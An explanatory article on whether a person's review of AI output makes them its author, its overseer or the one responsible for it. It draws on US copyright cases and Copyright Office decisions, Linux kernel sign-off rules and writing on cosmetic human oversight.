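# When Human Review of AI Output Counts as Authorship or Oversight

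## What people claim when they say they reviewed AI output

Human review of AI output means that a person looks over the text, images, code or decisions an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces before anyone relies on them. Organisations cite this review when they apply for copyright, when a law requires a human check, and when someone has to answer for something that went wrong. "Review" can mean anything from a week of careful checking to a single click. Much of the work now falls to ordinary users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that chat services tell users to check important information, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, ask users for approval along the way.

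In an invented example, Ruth works for a small firm of building surveyors. She asks an AI system to draft a report on whether a client's balcony is safe, scrolls through the fourteen pages it produces, and presses "Approve". The firm's software puts her name on the cover. The report gives a load limit twice what the balcony can bear. Months later, a copyright registrar asks who wrote the report, because the firm wants to register it to stop a rival from copying the text. A building regulator asks who checked it. The client, who broke a leg when the balcony collapsed, asks who is responsible for it. The firm tells all three that Ruth reviewed and approved the report.

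### Authorship, oversight and responsibility

The registrar's question is about authorship. The author of a work is the person who originated its protected expression, meaning the particular words, images or arrangement that convey an idea. Anyone may repeat the idea that an old balcony needs a load limit, but the sentences and layout a report uses to explain the limit are expression. A firm claims authorship to get exclusive rights over that expression. In the United States, copyright arises automatically once an author fixes an original work in a tangible form, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes further benefits of registering, including the ability to enforce the right in court.

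The regulator wants to know about oversight, which is review by a person who has both the ability to notice that an output is wrong and the power to change or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include both requirements in a longer definition, in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. They add that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to act.

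Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight for high-risk uses of AI, so showing oversight can help an organisation get permission to use a system. It also earns trust, sometimes more than it deserves. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool, DocBot, to draw up treatment plans. One hospital applies the plans automatically, while doctors at the other review them and can adapt them. Patients may well prefer the hospital where doctors review the plans, because they assume that a doctor can explain a plan, listen to an objection and answer for a mistake. Those assumptions are wrong if the doctor cannot understand DocBot's results or has no authority to change them, and a doctor's approval does not in itself make a diagnosis more accurate.

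The client wants to know who is responsible for explaining the report, correcting it and bearing the consequences, which may include compensation. An accepted claim of responsibility gives the client a person or company to turn to. The firm may use the same claim to make the mistake look more like Ruth's and less like its own.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If Ruth had typed every word of the report herself and sent it out unread, she would be its author, but nobody would have overseen it. A senior engineer who spotted the wrong load limit and stopped the report would have exercised oversight without writing a sentence. The firm's owner might have to compensate the client without writing or reading any of it.

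A person can take on responsibility by declaring it. "I will answer for this report" is a promise, and the client can hold Ruth to it, although it does not release anyone else who already had to answer for the report. But "I wrote this" and "I checked this" describe the past, so signing them does not make them true.

### One signature for all three

A sign-off is a recorded approval of an output, whether or not anyone checked it first. It may be a signature, a ticked box, a byline or a log entry. People commonly offer it as proof of authorship, oversight and responsibility all at once, and the rules they work under sometimes encourage this.

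For example, programmers who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives their real name. For AI-generated code, that line covers where the code came from, who checked it and who answers for it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the line. The human who submits the code must add it, review all the AI-generated code, make sure that it meets the licence terms and take "full responsibility for the contribution". This guidance shipped with version 7.0 of the kernel in 2026, according to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), an article on the Linux news site It's FOSS.

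The certificate that the line refers to, the Developer's Certificate of Origin, covers much less. *Sign your work*, the kernel's signing instructions, sets out its terms. The signer certifies one of three things: that she created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it, that it builds on earlier work whose licence permits this, or that somebody else certified it and she is passing it on unmodified. A person who wrote none of the code can therefore sign truthfully. No clause mentions reading or testing the code. The duty to review AI-generated code comes from the separate guidance, and someone who sees only the signature cannot tell whether the signer reviewed the code.

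Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should disclose which tools they used, what prompts they gave, which parts of the work the tools affected and how they tested the result. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they cannot, the maintainers, who decide which contributions to accept, may reject the work without examining it in detail.

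In medical journals, a byline carries both credit and accountability. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires authors to agree to be accountable for the work. It excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality. The requirement is reasonable, but a byline does not show that the person named has met it.

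### How a prompt becomes an output

The contribution Ruth could claim depends partly on what the system did. A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to an input, usually a prompt describing what the user wants. A text model works in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one at random, weighted by those likelihoods, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Midjourney, an image generator, starts with random visual noise and turns it into a picture that fits the prompt.

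The same prompt gives different outputs because the model draws tokens at random. When a new run draws a different token, the rest of the text continues from that token. Some systems let the user fix the seed, the number that starts the process, and get nearly the same result again, though the U.S. Copyright Office notes that even these systems cannot always guarantee perfect consistency.

Turning off the randomness does not fully solve the problem either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending 1,000 identical requests to a model set to always choose the most likely token. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because the number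 of requests a server processes together varies, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds the results. When the company redesigned the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical.

A reviewer's approval covers one output and does not carry over to the next. If Ruth approves a report on Monday and runs the same prompt on Tuesday, she has a new report that nobody has read. The prompt also leaves much of the content open. Someone who types "draft a safety report on this balcony" chooses the task and the subject, but the system writes the sentences. The output may include content the user did not specify and leave out content she asked for, and some systems expand or rewrite the prompt before acting on it.

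### What a reviewer can do with an output

Once the draft arrives, Ruth can do any of the following, alone or in combination:

- accept it as it stands;
- select it from several drafts that the system produced;
- edit it, whether to improve the wording or to correct a figure;
- reject it, and write the report herself or ask for another draft;
- investigate, for instance by comparing the load limit with the original drawings or going to measure the beams.

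Selecting and editing shape the finished work, so they are most relevant to authorship. Editing is also a form of oversight when it corrects a mistake. Rejecting and investigating are mainly forms of oversight. For people whose job is to oversee a system, Gaube and colleagues add halting a process, flagging a case and escalating it.

Acceptance is harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth spends a day on site, finds every figure in a draft correct and accepts it unchanged. The report is word for word the one she would have sent if she had accepted the draft without checking it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) helps explain what her day on site added. It distinguishes a gate, where no output takes effect until a person acts, from a switch, where outputs take effect by default and a person can step in. Someone who watches at a switch and rightly leaves an output alone has not changed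 it, but her watching still matters because she would have prevented a defective one.

Ruth's "Approve" button is a gate. It guarantees that somebody acted before the report went out, but not that anyone read it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws the strict conclusion that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

### Cosmetic review and responsibility laundering

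A review is cosmetic if the reviewer would have signed off whether the output was right or wrong. That doesn't depend only on how long she spent or whether she acted in good faith. Ruth might read all fourteen pages carefully and still approve any load limit because she cannot do structural calculations. Or she might be competent but have only four minutes, or a manager who forbids rejections. A sign-off can also be cosmetic for one kind of error and genuine for another. For example, Ruth might still have caught a wrong address.

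Other writers use related terms. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications that use language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. It warns that review of every output tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the text is fluent enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. These terms describe the reviewer's conduct and circumstances, whereas cosmetic review is defined by what would have happened to a wrong output, so it also includes review by a diligent reader who could never have spotted the error.

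Responsibility laundering is using a person's sign-off to make a decision look like theirs when the system or the organisation determined it. A cosmetic review alone does not qualify. If Ruth clicked without reading, and the firm admits this and compensates the client, nobody has laundered responsibility. The firm does launder responsibility if it sent her forty reports an hour, treated each rejection as a delay, and now tells the client that the load limit was Ruth's professional judgement.

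The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It also adopts the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make but in which they follow the system's recommendation in practice. Gaube and colleagues describe reviewers in badly designed oversight as having the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm.

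Vague language makes such arrangements easier to defend. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to imply safety without examining what the human does or achieves. The title adapts "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is.

### The order in which to judge a claim

Anyone judging the firm's reply should first identify the claim. "Ruth reviewed it" could mean that she wrote the report, that she checked it or that she will answer for it, and the firm should have to say which. If it claims more than one, each should be examined separately.

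The next thing to establish is what Ruth did, in enough detail to check. This includes whether she accepted, selected, edited, rejected or investigated the output, and which parts of the report this affected. The questions about tools, prompts, portions and testing in the Linux kernel documentation are a useful model, because "I reviewed it" answers none of them. A useful answer would be that Ruth rewrote the introduction, corrected the address and accepted the load calculation unchanged.

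The judge can apply the right test only after that. For authorship in the United States, this is the control test, in which the Copyright Office asks whether a human determined the expressive elements of the output. Under this test, Ruth's introduction may matter a good deal and the load calculation hardly at all. Legal duties of oversight vary, but the judge needs to know at least whether she could have noticed the wrong load limit and stopped the report. The introduction is irrelevant to that question. For responsibility, the judge has to look beyond Ruth, at who chose the system, who set her workload and who made the final decision.

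Evidence comes last because the test determines which evidence is relevant. An edit history with two hundred wording changes may support a claim of authorship, but it does not show that anyone checked the load limit. Site notes and calculations could show that, though they would not make Ruth an author. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends explicitly testing reviewers' power instead of relying on nominal claims about a human in the loop. Its proposals include a minimum allowance for review, access to primary evidence and a defined way to override the system. The most useful evidence about responsibility is probably in the firm's own documents: Ruth's job description, her targets and any instructions about rejecting drafts. The approval record should also go into the file, but it establishes only that someone using Ruth's account pressed the approval button at a particular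 time.

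## Deciding whether the reviewer is an author

Ruth's firm wants to register the balcony report, so the registrar has to decide whether Ruth is the author of any of it. US copyright law has no special rule for people who review AI output. The registrar applies the control test by checking whether Ruth determined the report's expressive elements. The Copyright Office built this test from court cases about photographs, sculptures, software and maps.

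Whether a person is an author depends on how they used the AI system, since the same program can assist an author or replace one. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a writer who asks an AI system for an outline and then writes the piece herself is still its author, as is a musician who uses a system to come up with ideas for a song. Authorship is harder to decide when expressive choices in the finished work come from the system.

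### Whose choices the work contains

In Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (1884), a lithography company argued that Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde had no author because a machine had produced it. The Supreme Court disagreed. It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and found that Sarony had decided how the picture would look by posing Wilde, selecting and arranging the costume and draperies, arranging the light and shade, and drawing out the expression he wanted.

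Copyright protects a photograph only as far as it reflects the photographer's own decisions, according to later cases cited in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief in a case discussed below. In Mannion v. Coors Brewing (2005), the photographer could not claim his subject's face, torso and hands. In Harney v. Sony Pictures (2013), the copyright did not cover the piggyback pose of a father and daughter, their clothes or the church behind them. Courts therefore look at a work element by element, and a person can be the author of only some of those elements.

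In Feist v. Rural Telephone Service (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court called the level of creativity required of an author "extremely low". It also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which effort alone could earn copyright, and confirmed that nobody can own facts. Ruth's day of checking on site therefore doesn't count toward authorship. Even if she corrected the load limit, she would have no claim to it, because what a balcony can bear is a fact.

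### Directing, supervising and approving

Most people who review AI output have told a system what they want and then looked at the result. The closest precedents are disputes between people who commission works and people who make them.

In Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid (1989), a nonprofit organisation conceived of a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The Supreme Court described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The artist had done that by sketching the design and carrying it out. An appeal court had earlier considered whether the organisation might be a joint author. The U.S. Copyright Office reads that opinion as holding that commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed directions was not enough, because such directions are ideas.

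S.O.S. v. Payday (1989) involved a woman who told programmers what tasks her employer's software had to perform and how it should sort data. She wrote none of the code and knew no programming language. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that someone who merely describes what a commissioned work should do or look like is not its joint author.

Asking for changes does little to make a reviewer an author either. In Geshwind v. Garrick (1990), a New York federal court held that a producer who made suggestions and wanted details changed was not the creator of an animation. In BancTraining Video Systems v. First American (1992), the Sixth Circuit held that providing sketches, ideas or supervision does not make a person a joint author. That holding covers much of what firms call human review, since a supervisor can oversee every stage of a work without determining how any of it is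 expressed.

The case closest to Ruth clicking "Approve" is M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes (1990), which the U.S. Copyright Office relies on in its brief. A builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings. The Eleventh Circuit held that he was not an author of the drawings.

A person can be the author of something that someone else physically produced. In Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce (1991), the claimant had assembled a set of maps and taken them to a printer, who brought them to the same scale, relettered the street names and marked diving sites. The claimant had directed this work in specific detail, and the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. The Third Circuit accepted that he could be the author, but said that when one person has another put a work into physical form, the process has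 to be "rote or mechanical transcription".

Ruth would meet the standard in Andrien if she dictated the report to speech-recognition software that typed what she said. The prompt "Draft a safety report on this balcony" is much closer to the instructions in Payday, because it leaves the sentences, their order and emphasis to the system.

### What Thaler v. Perlmutter settled

None of those cases involved AI. The first that did was fairly easy, because the applicant said that no human had created the work. In 2018 Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by a program he called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, according to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article for lawyers.

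The Copyright Office refused registration, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023. In 2025 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit agreed and held that the Copyright Act requires a human being to author a work "in the first instance". It relied on provisions of the Act that make little sense if the author is a machine. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights can pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application must state the author's nationality or domicile.

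The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. It also did not consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, since he had not properly raised that argument with the Copyright Office. The court accepted that people can copyright work they make with the help of AI, but declined to say how much AI help would rule out copyright.

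The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which argued Thaler's side. The refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. A group of professors had urged the Court to take the case, arguing that the Copyright Office's approach to human authorship was unworkable and created legal uncertainty, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025).

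Thaler would decide the registrar's case only if the firm named the AI system as the author. If the firm named Ruth, the registrar would still have to work out what she contributed.

### How the Copyright Office analyses prompts

Ruth's first contribution was a prompt. In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone did not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, given the technology then generally available.

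The Office first reasons that a sufficiently creative prompt may be copyrightable as a piece of writing, but that this gives its writer no rights in whatever a system produces from it. It then treats prompts as instructions, which convey ideas, and applies the cases on commissioned work. It sees an important difference that counts against the AI user, because someone who hires an artist can oversee, direct and understand the artist's contribution, whereas even developers often cannot explain why a system included one element and left out another.

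To show the gap between prompt and output, the Office asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also asked for fog, storm and "highly detailed wood", and specified the lighting, framing and image quality. The picture included the spectacles and pipe, but not the detailed wood. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or facial expression, so the system supplied them, along with a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

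The second cat is useful evidence because both pictures came from one prompt, so the differences between them cannot have come from the person who wrote it. An examiner can do the same check by running a prompt again, because whatever changes was not the user's decision. Features that stay the same may come from the prompt or from the model's tendencies, so they are not necessarily the user's decisions. The second cat does not prove that control requires repeatability. A user who fixed the seed could get nearly the same cat every time and would still not have chosen its breed.

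Many users revise their prompts, sometimes hundreds of times. The U.S. Copyright Office rejects the claim that this makes them authors, for two reasons. Effort does not count, as Feist established, and a revised prompt works the same way as the first one. The Office compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The final output reflects her acceptance of the system's interpretation.

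The comparison with dice is a little too strong, since changing a prompt changes the odds. Someone who gets a grey cat and adds the word "orange" will probably get an orange one. But she has only narrowed her idea. There are still countless ways to draw an orange cat, and the system determines which one she gets.

Some respondents to the Office's call for comments pointed out that authors often leave things to chance. Jackson Pollock did not control exactly where his paint landed, and a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera in a forest does not control when an animal walks past. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. Copyright in the wildlife photograph rests mainly on the photographer's choice of angle, location, speed and exposure, and perhaps on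 later editing. In both cases, the artist set limits on chance. An AI user also sets some limits, and the Office accepts that the issue is the degree of human control.

Others think a detailed prompt can already provide enough of it. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should count as the author if she instructs a system in enough detail for the output to reflect her original conception. Another commenter, Christa Laser, wrote that detailed prompts can give users remarkable control over lighting, pose, style, expressions and setting. Even sceptics such as the Authors Guild, which represents writers, and the law professor Daniel Gervais accept that a prompt could occasionally be specific enough.

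The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the output a prompt can determine, and the answer may change. The Office says it might reach a different conclusion if systems gave users more control over expressive elements, but that automatic rewriting of prompts could reinforce its current one.

"Original conception" is the weak point in the professors' proposal, because an output can match what someone had in mind even if she hadn't worked out how to express it. Ruth may have imagined a clear, cautious report with a summary at the front, and the system may have given her exactly that. She would recognise it as the report she wanted without having composed its sentences.

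Whether a prompt contributes expression is often easier to tell with text, because the prompt and the output are both words. If Ruth types a paragraph into her prompt and it appears in the report, that paragraph is hers. If she lists ten defects and the system writes them up, the prose is the system's and she has supplied only facts.

### Authorship by adoption

Ruth's firm could concede all this and argue instead that Ruth became the author by clicking "Approve". Under this legal theory, called authorship by adoption, it does not matter where the words came from, because Ruth read them, judged them to be right and accepted them as her own.

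The theory goes back to Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts (1951), a case about mezzotint engravings of paintings in the public domain. The defendant argued that the engravings were mere copies with no copyright of their own. The Second Circuit found them different enough from the paintings to qualify, and added that the differences did not have to be deliberate. Bad eyesight, or the shock of a clap of thunder, might cause a copyist to produce a variation by accident, and "the 'author' may adopt it as his and copyright it".

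There is a reasonable case for applying this to AI. Artists often discover what they want by seeing it, and it would be hard to make them prove which effects they planned. The Second Circuit noticed that problem in Chamberlin v. Uris Sales (1945) and left open whether an unintended variation can be original. In comments quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office, the Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared a user who keeps prompting until the output matches what she wants with a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches his vision. The association argued that although each step may be unpredictable, whoever decides when the work is finished has ultimate control over it.

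The comparison leaves out who makes the dabs. If the painter dislikes a patch of blue, he paints over it himself, and the new patch is his expression even if his hand slips. So is the mark the engraver makes when thunder startles him. The U.S. Copyright Office argues in its brief that Bell concerned a person's own expression, deliberate or inadvertent, and gave nobody a right to adopt expression from another source. It also notes that a New York court has described the passage as dictum, a remark the judges did not need to make to decide the case.

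Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo make two objections in a 2019 law review article that the Office quotes. If people could become authors by adopting a finished work, without taking any part in giving it physical form, the law would name the wrong author and give adopters rights in ideas. Before the output exists, an adopter has at most an idea of what would satisfy her. Afterwards, she recognises that this output does, but approving it adds no expression to it.

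Gervais offers a simpler argument. If he goes to a gallery of African savanna paintings hoping to find one of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance, finding it there does not make him the painter.

The gallery comparison is imperfect because the elephant was already on the wall, whereas the user's output would not exist if she hadn't asked for it. But that difference does not support the theory. People who commission work also cause it to exist, and the courts in Payday and M.G.B. Homes did not treat them as authors on that ground.

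The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that adopting an AI output does not in itself make someone its author. It compared choosing among uncontrolled outputs to curating a living garden, referring to Kelley v. Chicago Park District (2011). In that case, the Seventh Circuit denied copyright in a wildflower garden because natural forces had determined its form. The Office also agreed with the Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre, that selecting a single output is not a creative act. Selecting and arranging many pieces can be creative, but the person then has rights only in the selection and arrangement.

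The strongest reason to reject adoption as a basis for authorship may be that approval plays no part in ordinary authorship. A novelist who hates her first draft and locks it in a drawer still has copyright in it because she wrote it. If an author doesn't need to approve her own work, it is hard to see how approving somebody else's output could make a person an author. If a reviewer controlled the expression before approving it, her claim to authorship rests on that earlier control.

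### The dispute in Allen v. Perlmutter

A case in Colorado tests these arguments. In 2022 Jason Allen won the state fair's fine arts competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with Midjourney. 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist* reports that the win outraged artists around the world.

Allen told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney gave him a grid of four images. He used its "variations" feature to get four more images similar to one he had chosen, and eventually picked an image he found acceptable. He then increased its resolution, corrected flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. The Office refused to register the picture because he would not disclaim the AI-generated material, and he sued in 2024.

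IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) describes the artist's motion, in which he argues that his picture easily meets the low standard for creativity set in *Feist* and notes that it won a competition. The Office's objection was that Midjourney had produced most of the expression in the picture. It never found that the picture lacked creativity, so his argument does not answer the objection.

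His argument about photography is better. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* describes him as arguing that courts have never denied photographers copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over specific results, so demanding it from him is arbitrary. He reads Sarony as requiring courts to look for the creative elements that a person did control. He says his included women in Victorian dresses performing opera on a stage, their space helmets, an audience and a window onto the outside world. He also argues that the Copyright Act does not restrict which tools an author may use, and that the Office took its phrase "traditional elements of authorship" from a 1965 remark by the Register of Copyrights and turned it into a legal test.

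The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief in support. He points out that this is the first federal court to review the Office's authorship test as applied to someone who used prompts to generate an image. He argues that the refusal conflicts with the Copyright Act and Supreme Court precedent, and that the Office disregarded how copyright has accommodated new technologies and methods of creating.

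The U.S. Copyright Office compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. Its best evidence is Midjourney's output from other people's prompts. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs with different shapes, shades and eyes. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. Midjourney warned users in its own instructions that anything they left out would be "randomized", and that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake.

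The brief also argues that even if courts don't require photographers to control everything in a picture, they don't let them own everything in it, and Allen claimed the whole picture. This seems to me a correct reading of Mannion and Harney, but it leaves open what Allen could claim if he asked for less. He would say the helmets and dresses. But a woman in a Victorian dress and a space helmet is an idea until someone decides on the folds of the dress, the shape of the helmet and the way she stands. The Court in Sarony credited the photographer with decisions of that kind.

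Allen also has a problem with evidence. He refused to give the Office his prompts, saying that it would be like explaining a magic trick, so the Office could not compare them with the output. He gave only a general description of them, which covered matters such as subject, tone, colour and composition. The government says that he did not claim in this description to have specified the number of people, the dresses or the placement of the lights. Because the court reviews the decision on the record the Office had, details he added later may not help him.

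The government says in a footnote to its brief that the case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, that offer some ability to edit an image step by step in plain English. It also says that nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. Allen did slightly more than accept a whole image or reject it and try again, because the variations feature carried the style and composition of a chosen image into the next four. But the record does not show that he could change one element and keep everything else.

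Step-by-step editing weakens the re-rolling argument. The U.S. Copyright Office said in its 2025 report that Midjourney's tools for regenerating a selected region can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements, which prompts alone do not. If Ruth tells a system to move the warning about the balcony to the first page and leave the rest of the report alone, she has decided where the warning goes. Whether many such instructions add up to authorship is unsettled. Geshwind suggests that requests for changes, such as "Make the conclusion firmer", are not enough when someone else works out how to carry them out. Dictating a new conclusion word for word would satisfy Andrien, because it leaves nothing to work out.

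In June 2026 the Artificial Inventor Project listed no ruling in the case, and the latest filing it listed was Allen's reply of 27 February. An examiner relying on the case would need to check for a later ruling. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* gives the case number as 1:24-cv-02665 and the judge as William J. Martinez. The ruling may decide less than either side would like. The judge will interpret the Copyright Act for himself, but the government argues that he must defer to the Office's findings of fact. It also argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only send Allen's application back for reconsideration.

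### Questions for an examiner, in order

1. **Does the application name a human author?** If it names only an AI system, Thaler requires a refusal.
2. **Which parts does that person claim to have authored?** "The report" is too vague. The claimant should identify passages, images or an arrangement, and the examiner should put the remaining questions about each of them separately.
3. **Who or what produced the expression in that part?** If the claimant wrote or drew it herself, go straight to question 7.
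4. **What did the claimant specify before the system produced it?** Ask for the prompts and the unedited output. A general description of the prompts is not enough, as Allen's case shows.
5. **Could the system have followed those instructions and produced something noticeably different?** If it could, the claimant did not determine the features that might have differed. Running the prompt again may reveal some of them.
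6. **Did later instructions fix particular elements, or only produce more versions to choose from?** Credit the claimant with an element if she specified it so exactly that the system had only to carry out the instruction. Give no credit for the number of attempts, for supervision or for accepting the result.
7. **Is what remains at least slightly creative?** Under Feist, most writing and drawing will qualify, but a corrected figure or address will not.

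If Ruth only typed her one-line prompt, scrolled and pressed "Approve", her claim to authorship fails at question 5, because the system could have written many different reports from the same prompt. If she also rewrote the introduction in her own words, she is almost certainly its author, but she has no claim to the pages she left unchanged, even if she read them all.

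## Separating, disclosing and proving the human part

If Ruth rewrote the introduction and left the other pages alone, her firm can register the introduction, but it must tell the Copyright Office which part she wrote. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), a policy statement that took effect on 16 March 2023, requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated content in the work and briefly explain what the human author contributed.

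### Filling in the form

The firm has to use the Office's Standard Application, because the other forms have no field for excluding material. In the "Author Created" field, it would describe Ruth's contribution, perhaps as "text of introduction". Under "Material Excluded", it would disclaim the rest with an entry such as "text of all other sections, generated by artificial intelligence". Under the guidance, applicants should not list an AI system, or the company behind it, as an author just because they used the system. The firm would name itself as the author, since US law treats an employer as the author of what its staff write as part of their jobs.

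An applicant who has creatively combined human and AI material can claim the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the two, with a short description of each. Applicants who don't know what to write can state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact them. Sometimes it will decide that they don't need to exclude anything.

Applicants must exclude AI-generated content unless the amount is *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter. The U.S. Copyright Office sets no percentage, but refers to its existing rule that applicants need not disclaim brief quotes and short phrases taken from earlier works. Under that rule, Ruth would not have to exclude a phrase the AI system suggested for her introduction, but she would have to exclude the roughly thirteen pages it wrote. In Jason Allen's case, the Office could tell that most of Midjourney's image was still there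 just by comparing two pictures, and it admitted that later cases might be less clear.

Disclaimers are much older than generative AI. According to the Office's brief in that case, application forms asked applicants to identify the new matter in a work as early as 1909. A publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to an old novel in the public domain has to exclude the novel in the same way. The disclaimer can be brief and need not list the tools used or the proportion each produced.

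Once the Office approves the claim, it issues a certificate that covers only the human contribution. In court, the certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts on it are correct, including who created the material. An opponent who disputes that Ruth wrote the introduction would have to show that she didn't.

### How the Office decided five applications

The Office has applied these principles to quite different kinds of contribution. It decided *Zarya of the Dawn* shortly before it published the guidance.

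| Work | What the person did | What the Office registered |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book | Wrote the text, generated the images with Midjourney and arranged both on the pages | The text, and the selection and arrangement of text and images |
| *Rose Enigma*, a picture | Drew an image by hand and gave it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a text prompt | The human expression only |
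| *Suryast*, a picture | Gave an AI program a photograph he had taken, a Van Gogh painting and a number for the strength of the style | Nothing |
| *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a novel | Generated text with ChatGPT and, according to her lawyer, edited almost every line | The selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated text |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture | Chose one of three generated images and regenerated parts of it more than 35 times | The selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material |

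*Rose Enigma* and *Suryast* both began with the applicant's own picture. Kristina Kashtanova, who also created *Zarya*, submitted the hand drawing and the prompt along with the finished *Rose Enigma*. The prompt included terms such as "photorealism" and "cinematic lighting", according to IPWatchdog's *The U.S. Copyright Office, GenAI, and the Advancement of Culture* (2025). The Office's limited registration excluded everything except human expression. According to the Office's 2025 report, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?*, when someone puts their own work into an AI system, copyright covers whatever human expression is still perceptible in the output.

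Kashtanova's lawyers had asked for more, arguing that the picture was "not random" because anyone who put the same drawing and text into the same models would get the same result (Law360, 2023). That would make the result repeatable, but it wouldn't show who chose the details.

Ankit Sahni based his claim to authorship of *Suryast* on the sunset, the clouds, the outline of a building and the sky filling the top two-thirds of the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023) rejected his claim because the program, RAGHAV, had determined whether those elements appeared, where they went and what colours they had. Sahni did not claim to have changed the picture afterwards, and choosing one number for the strength of a style was too trivial to count as authorship. The Office told him he could apply to register his original photograph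 separately.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile. Kashtanova's drawing, like Sahni's photograph, existed before the AI system used it, yet the Office protected what survived of the drawing in the final picture. The outcomes may differ partly because Sahni claimed the whole picture, while the *Rose Enigma* registration left out the machine's contribution. The Office had also told Sahni that nobody could separate his contribution from the program's. After the 2025 report, an applicant in his position would probably do better to claim only the parts of the photograph that are still recognisable.

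### Why editing every line may not protect the text

Copyright can cover a person's changes to AI output if the changes are creative enough in themselves. In an appeal over Elisa Shupe's AI-assisted novel, her lawyer argued that she had adjusted "almost every line in some way", altering both word choice and sentence structure, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026). But the registration she received in April 2024 does not cover the text. The Fashion Law interprets this to mean that she could sue someone who copied the book as it stands, but probably not someone who rearranged the text first.

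One likely difficulty is that each change is too small to be creative. Replacing "big" with "large" is not creative, and under *Feist* the work of doing it ten thousand times earns no protection. Similarly, Mello and Esquenet (2023), two lawyers who analysed the *Zarya* decision, report that the Office found Kashtanova's changes to the heroine's lips and mouth in one image "too minor and imperceptible" to protect.

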